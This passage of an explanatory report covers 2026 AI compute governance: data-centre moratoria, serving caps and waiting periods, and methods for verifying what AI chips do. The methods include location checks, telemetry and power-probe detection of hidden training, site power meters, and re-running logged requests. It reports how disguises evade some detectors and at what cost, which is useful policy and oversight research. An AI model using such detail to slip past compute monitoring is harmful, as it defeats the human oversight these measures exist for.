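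A tax on tokens sold also doesn't apply to a developer's internal use, which makes research a slightly more attractive use of its chips, while a tax on chip-hours treats internal use and sales alike.

### Limits on building

Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate in March 2026. It would halt "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects" until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the halt, according to the text quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. It would also restrict exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without similar safeguards, according to w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, which covers expansions of existing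 sites, on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS, gave the bill little chance of passing either chamber. Democrats then won both houses in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, but such legislation would still need President Trump's signature.

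States and towns have moved faster. On 14 July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, which lasts up to a year while officials write rules to protect the environment and the electricity grid (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). It covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts. Projects totalling more than 12 gigawatts, including data centres, were waiting for grid connections in the state (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Legislators in 14 states have introduced restrictions, and Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that at least one city or county in most states has moved to pause construction, but that governors elsewhere have hesitated to copy New York.

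By SemiAnalysis' ratio, fifty megawatts powers about 24,000 GB300 chips, more than twice Aguirre's cap, so a developer could build a very large service in New York without exceeding the limit. A developer who wanted a bigger site could build in another state. This is especially easy for inference, because users hardly notice a few hundredths of a second of extra network delay.

A national halt would be much harder to avoid, but slow to take effect. Sites already under construction would presumably open, and owners of existing sites might still replace old chips with better ones, depending on how regulators interpret "upgrading". After that, if capacity would otherwise have grown 3.4-fold in a year, a year with no growth would leave it at about 30% of trend. Rents on existing chips would rise, so the cloud companies that already own most of them would gain while newcomers paid more. This would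 conflict with the sponsors' concern about the power of technology companies.

Moratoria also have little to do with which models run or how they run. The grounds for New York's moratorium are water, power and climate, and a town that blocks a data centre over electricity bills achieves its aim even if the chips go elsewhere. Only the federal version has much force as a restraint on AI, and it does not distinguish between computing for a hospital's software and computing for a developer's next training run.

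### A wait before internal use

Other proposals restrict only what developers do with their own models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei suggested a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He paired the wait with outside testing and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. That July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not specify a waiting period.

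Anthropic's three Fable releases came roughly two to three months apart, about as long as a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each release counted as "much stronger", a model would finish its wait around the time its successor was ready. The rule would probably apply only to larger improvements, and a developer could avoid it by releasing several smaller ones. Even if a model had to wait, the loss would be modest because researchers could keep using the older model.

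Unlike a cap, such a wait could also free chips to serve customers, because researchers would not be using them to run the new model. But if a developer could sell a model that its own researchers were barred from using, rivals could use it for their research first. To prevent this, the wait would have to cover release as well, or bind every leading developer's use of every such model. The White House adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). That charge fits the testing requirements, which favour companies with large compliance teams, better than the wait, which would restrict the leading developer most.

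### Where capped chips go

A cap on serving would leave developers with chips whose output they can't sell. Most of those chips can also do research, so developers would have a strong incentive to use them that way. If a cap halved serving and all the freed chips moved to research, research capacity would grow by about 18% at Anthropic, based on its spending in the first half of 2026, and by about 50% at OpenAI, whose 2025 split between serving and research was roughly even. A rule meant to slow AI down could therefore speed up the next model.

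Customers pay for the research, though. Half of Anthropic's revenue in those six months was about $8.1 billion, slightly less than the company spent on compute. A developer that lost half its sales could charge its remaining customers more because of the scarcity, and investors might cover some of the gap, but it would struggle to keep the same fleet for long. The likely result is a burst of extra research followed by a slowdown. The burst could last a year or more if investors thought the cap was temporary.

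It is also unclear how much the extra chips would help. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past advances in training methods and found that even a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. If many advances need so few chips, adding chips speeds up progress less than proportionally. The finding also suggests that a cap would slow research less than its supporters hope.

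Developers could also use the freed chips for repeated rounds of distillation, the use of inference that most worries Ord. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, and within 36 hours it had passed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Ord wrote in 2025 that no developer had visibly made the method work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place, because the cost of generating long reasoning has fallen so fast, but can't observe the repeated distillation itself. A cap that counted only customers' tokens would miss all of this. European oversight would miss it too, because on Ord's reading it starts when a model reaches the market.

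The defenders would limit everything at once. Aguirre pairs his speed ceiling with the cap on total computation, and Scher and colleagues would ban some AI research outright, which they say is normally a bad idea. This closes the gap in theory, but it requires governments to know what every large group of chips is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals rely on technical tools that aren't yet good enough.

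### When a cap ends

If chip makers kept selling at the recent pace during a two-year cap on serving, capacity would be nearly 12 times as large at the end. Lifting the cap would release all of it at once. Without a cap, employers and regulators would have two years to adjust to the same growth. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days carries much less of this risk, since capacity grows only 22–35% in that time.

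Companies don't buy chips they expect to leave idle, so the size of the surge when a cap ends depends on how long they expected it to last. They would cut orders under a permanent cap, but not under one they expected to lapse after the next election. Short caps that governments might extend are therefore the most dangerous, because owners keep buying in the hope that the limit will end. A government could reduce the jump by raising the ceiling in steps. Raising it by about 23% a month would close a 12-fold gap in a year, if companies stopped buying chips in the meantime.

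Scher and colleagues face a similar problem because their treaty preserves existing chips. A country that broke the agreement could start training quickly. If governments instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to preserve the chips to keep today's AI services running, and they rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement to deter countries from breaking the agreement.

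### Many sites and ordinary users

Training a large model requires many closely connected chips, but Ord points out that inference can run in many places. Agents mostly exchange text, and one that writes 35 tokens per second produces about half a megabyte an hour, so agents in different countries could work on the same project over an ordinary internet connection. OpenAI could have met a per-cluster cap by dividing its late-2025 serving fleet into 35 parts. Aguirre's definition would still count every part that contributed to one output, and MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would apply even to small sites. But a regulator would have to find the sites and know which were cooperating.

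Any cap tight enough to matter would hurt useful services. Providers would probably favour paying users and existing contracts, as OpenAI did in August 2025, so free users and small companies without contracts would lose the most.

Aguirre thinks humanity would give up surprisingly little by stopping short of superintelligence. He argues that people have barely begun to use existing AI and that some of the most valuable systems are small. By his figures, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation. He accepts that some cures would arrive later and considers this a real loss. This is a reasonable defence of training caps but not of caps on serving, because people can only make better use of existing models if someone has the chips to run them.

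## Checking what chips are being used for

A cap on computation, an export condition or a ban on large training runs is of little use unless someone can check compliance. An inspector would need to find out how many chips exist, where they are, whether they are being used for training or serving, which model they run and how much output they produce. Researchers have methods for answering each question, but have tested most of them only on a few chips, on small models or in simulation.

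*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared work from undeclared work. For declared work, an inspector confirms that the models and outputs were produced as the operator claims. For undeclared work, the inspector accounts for all the time on known chips and looks for unreported sites. The paper proposes six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could still be circumvented until research advances substantially.

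### Counting and locating chips

Counting chips is the easiest part, because a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips and keep sales records. A registry would add to these records each chip's serial number, owner and site, and owners would update it when they sold or moved a chip. The registry would cost little, but it would miss smuggled chips because it would record only what owners declare.

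A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner declared it to be. Each modern AI chip holds a unique cryptographic key. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre. If the server is in Singapore, such a reply rules out mainland China. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away, so a slow reply doesn't show where the chip is.

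Chip makers could add such checks through a firmware update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported advanced chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

A separate security device mounted beside the chip would take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to two years to develop the devices and another year to manufacture them and fit them to existing chips. Someone would first have to find those chips, which wouldn't be necessary if the checks were built into new ones. If capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, chips installed after the change would make up about 70% of total capacity within a year.

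### Telling training from serving

Chips draw power differently during training and serving because only training involves repeatedly calculating and writing new parameter values.

Nvidia chips already measure their own power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their software identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. It did almost as well on types of chip it had not learned from. It caught 43–87% of the hardest disguised training when it had not seen that disguise before. The readings pass through software the operator controls, so the method also needs tamper-resistant hardware to sign them.

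A 3% false-alarm rate is high for a large site. If 10,000 chips were all serving customers, one round of checks would flag about 300 of them. Repeating the check would clear chips flagged by chance, but not chips running a legitimate job that always resembles training.

An inspector can check what a chip is doing without relying on the operator's software by clamping a current probe around the chip's power cables. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of training, inference and ordinary computing. Their software told the three apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered. They then disguised training in four ways. The software detected at least 99% of the training disguised in three of these ways and 48–88% in the fourth, and an extra rule raised the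 fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. The main drawback of the probe is that someone has to install and guard one on every chip the inspector wants to monitor.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the chip doing its declared work and had software flag anything else, rather than teaching the software what training looks like. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

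However, the chip was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours. It was serving for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out six false alarms an hour. The test also used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than Kimi K2.6. The reference recordings have to cover every kind of declared work and be made over several days with the inspector watching. If they are incomplete or corrupt, the monitor can miss training, so inspectors would need to test it regularly by running training themselves.

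### One meter for a whole site

A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be a far less intrusive way to check for AI training. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm in the power readings as it speeds up and slows down. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

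In simulated data, the software found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining a whole day's readings reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days. Under the most effective disguise the researchers found, 13% of training runs went undetected for a full day. In a small experiment, that disguise required 93% more computation to train an equally good model, which would be a heavy burden during a chip shortage.

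These are the most encouraging results for inspecting large sites, but they come from a model of a data centre. Some legitimate work also draws power in a regular rhythm, such as servers that do only prefill, or long batches of test questions. A battery that smooths a site's power draw, which grid operators may want anyway, could hide the rhythm unless the meter sits between the battery and the chips.

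Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place. The energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage, so the same amount of electricity can cover very different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity, which means they ruled out nothing. If the inspector could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9% at best, which at a site with 100,000 chips is still the work of about 80 racks.

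### Limits on links between chips

An inspector could also make large-scale training impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues explored this in a January 2024 RAND report as one way to let exporters sell chips that would otherwise need a licence. Each chip could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of others.

The idea relies on the fact that serving moves mostly text. By Epoch AI's estimates, a GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6 handles about 3.6 million input and output tokens per second, or roughly 14 megabytes of text. Racks training a model of that size together must exchange updates to all its parameters, about 500 gigabytes each time. Over a link with 100 times the capacity needed for the text, one exchange would take about six minutes instead of a second or so.

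But many providers now run prefill and decode on separate machines and send each user's KV cache between them. At 280 megabytes per request and 400 requests per second, this takes about 112 gigabytes per second for each rack. A link that fast could carry the training exchange in under five seconds. Regulators would therefore have to make providers keep both stages inside one group of chips, which would reduce efficiency somewhat, or set a looser limit that hinders training much less. Limiting links also would not stop a developer from training a small model within one group.

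Network taps would let inspectors compare the traffic between chips with the declared work, without slowing the work. Baker and colleagues list suitable taps, and software to interpret what they record, among the unsolved problems.

### Re-running logged requests

None of these measurements shows which model a provider is running. To check that, an inspector can rerun a logged request on a trusted copy of the declared model.

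Exact repetition is hard because the order in which chips round numbers depends on the hardware, the software and how many users share the batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) handles this statistically. The provider logs the prompt, the reply and the random seed used to choose between likely tokens. The inspector feeds the whole text through the trusted copy in one pass, which takes several times less compute than generating it. Software then compares each token in the logged reply with the one the trusted copy would have picked using the same seed, and averages the differences over many tokens.

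When the provider is honest, more than 98% of its tokens match the inspector's. In tests on three open-weight models, 300 tokens were enough to detect that a provider had cut the parameters to four bits, while subtler changes required 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the provider also stores a compressed record of the model's internal state, two tokens are enough to detect the four-bit version. The method did worse when the provider and the inspector used different chips, and it then missed the smallest deviations in the largest of the three models. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, which many providers use.

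Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that inference can be repeated exactly if the provider records a few more facts: the type of chip, the exact parameters, the software versions, how the model was divided among chips, and the batch size at each step. Results then matched to the last bit for almost every model tested. For a small model, software running on ordinary processors also reproduced the output of four types of Nvidia chip, so an inspector might not need the same hardware. Checking for an exact match also avoids disputes over what threshold counts as a pass.

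### How many requests to check

An inspector doesn't need to repeat everything. If a share f of the requests is undeclared or misreported, and the inspector checks n at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Requests checked | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,200 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 32,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 96% |

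The total number of requests doesn't appear in the formula, so checking a provider with a billion requests a day takes no more work than checking one with a million. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3 ÷ f checks. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would keep about three server processors busy for a day. Imitating a chip's rounding in software would raise that to 30 or more, which is still very few compared with the number of chips being inspected.

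The formula is only as good as the log, and it makes several assumptions:

- **The log is complete.** A request that the provider never recorded can't come up in the draw. To catch missing requests, the inspector has to draw from an independent record, such as a tap on the site's outside connection, and then look for each one in the log.
- The provider can't change the log after learning which requests the inspector chose.
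- Every check gives the right answer. If a check catches only half of the false records, f is in effect halved. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 3,200 checks on an honest provider would produce about 32 alarms, so the inspector would have to judge the overall rate and not single cases.
- Requests are of similar size. One boosted answer of 10 million tokens uses as much output as 10,000 ordinary answers, but has the same chance of selection as any one of them. Drawing requests in proportion to their tokens fixes this.

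Most rules would concern large amounts of undeclared work, which makes f large and the required sample small. A complete log is much harder to get than a big enough sample.

### Adding up the output

Secure hardware could help inspectors check that a site has declared all its work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes tamper-resistant devices that issue a signed receipt for each job. An inspector would add up the receipts and compare the total with what the site's chips could have done. If a site could do 100 units of work in a week and the receipts cover 65, the other 35 were either unused capacity or undeclared work. Large sites average only 60–80% of their power capacity, so gaps of this size would be normal, and the inspector would need power readings to confirm that the chips were idle. These devices are still at an early design stage.

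Token counts are easier to verify if they come from the same run as the answer. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes a system that uses cryptographic proofs or secure hardware to tie a customer's bill to the run that produced the output. The system is meant to protect customers from overcharging, but a tax on tokens would need much the same record.

In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and logs about a kilobyte per token. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then reveals who they are and demands proof that the declared model produced the answer. The log is small for one customer, but if every token in OpenAI's March 2026 API traffic needed a kilobyte, it would grow by about 22 petabytes a day, so the provider could keep it only briefly.

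### What remains hard

These methods mostly don't reach small sites. Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months, to leave smaller users alone. Enforcing MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites would mean inspecting a very large number of ordinary server rooms.

Older chips may lack the security features needed to produce signed reports, and inspectors can't fit new devices to chips that nobody has located. Older chips' share of total capacity shrinks quickly while capacity is growing, but they can still run open-weight models for years.

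Trade secrets are the main obstacle to re-running requests, because the inspector needs the model's parameters and the customers' prompts. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters guarded by both sides, where the inspector could run the check without taking the model away. A mathematical proof could in principle replace the inspector's copy of the model, but in one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite, proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system meant to produce proofs that anyone can check on an ordinary processor, while hiding the parameters and even the number of layers.

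Research that consists of inference may be the hardest use to check. A developer that runs agents on its next model, or generates answers for distillation, uses its chips in the same way as one that serves the public, so power readings can't distinguish the two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Re-running the requests would confirm which model produced the output but not what the developer did with it. A cap on customer use, or a waiting period before a model helps with research, would therefore depend on records of who received each answer. The November export rule depends on similar records of who the customers are.
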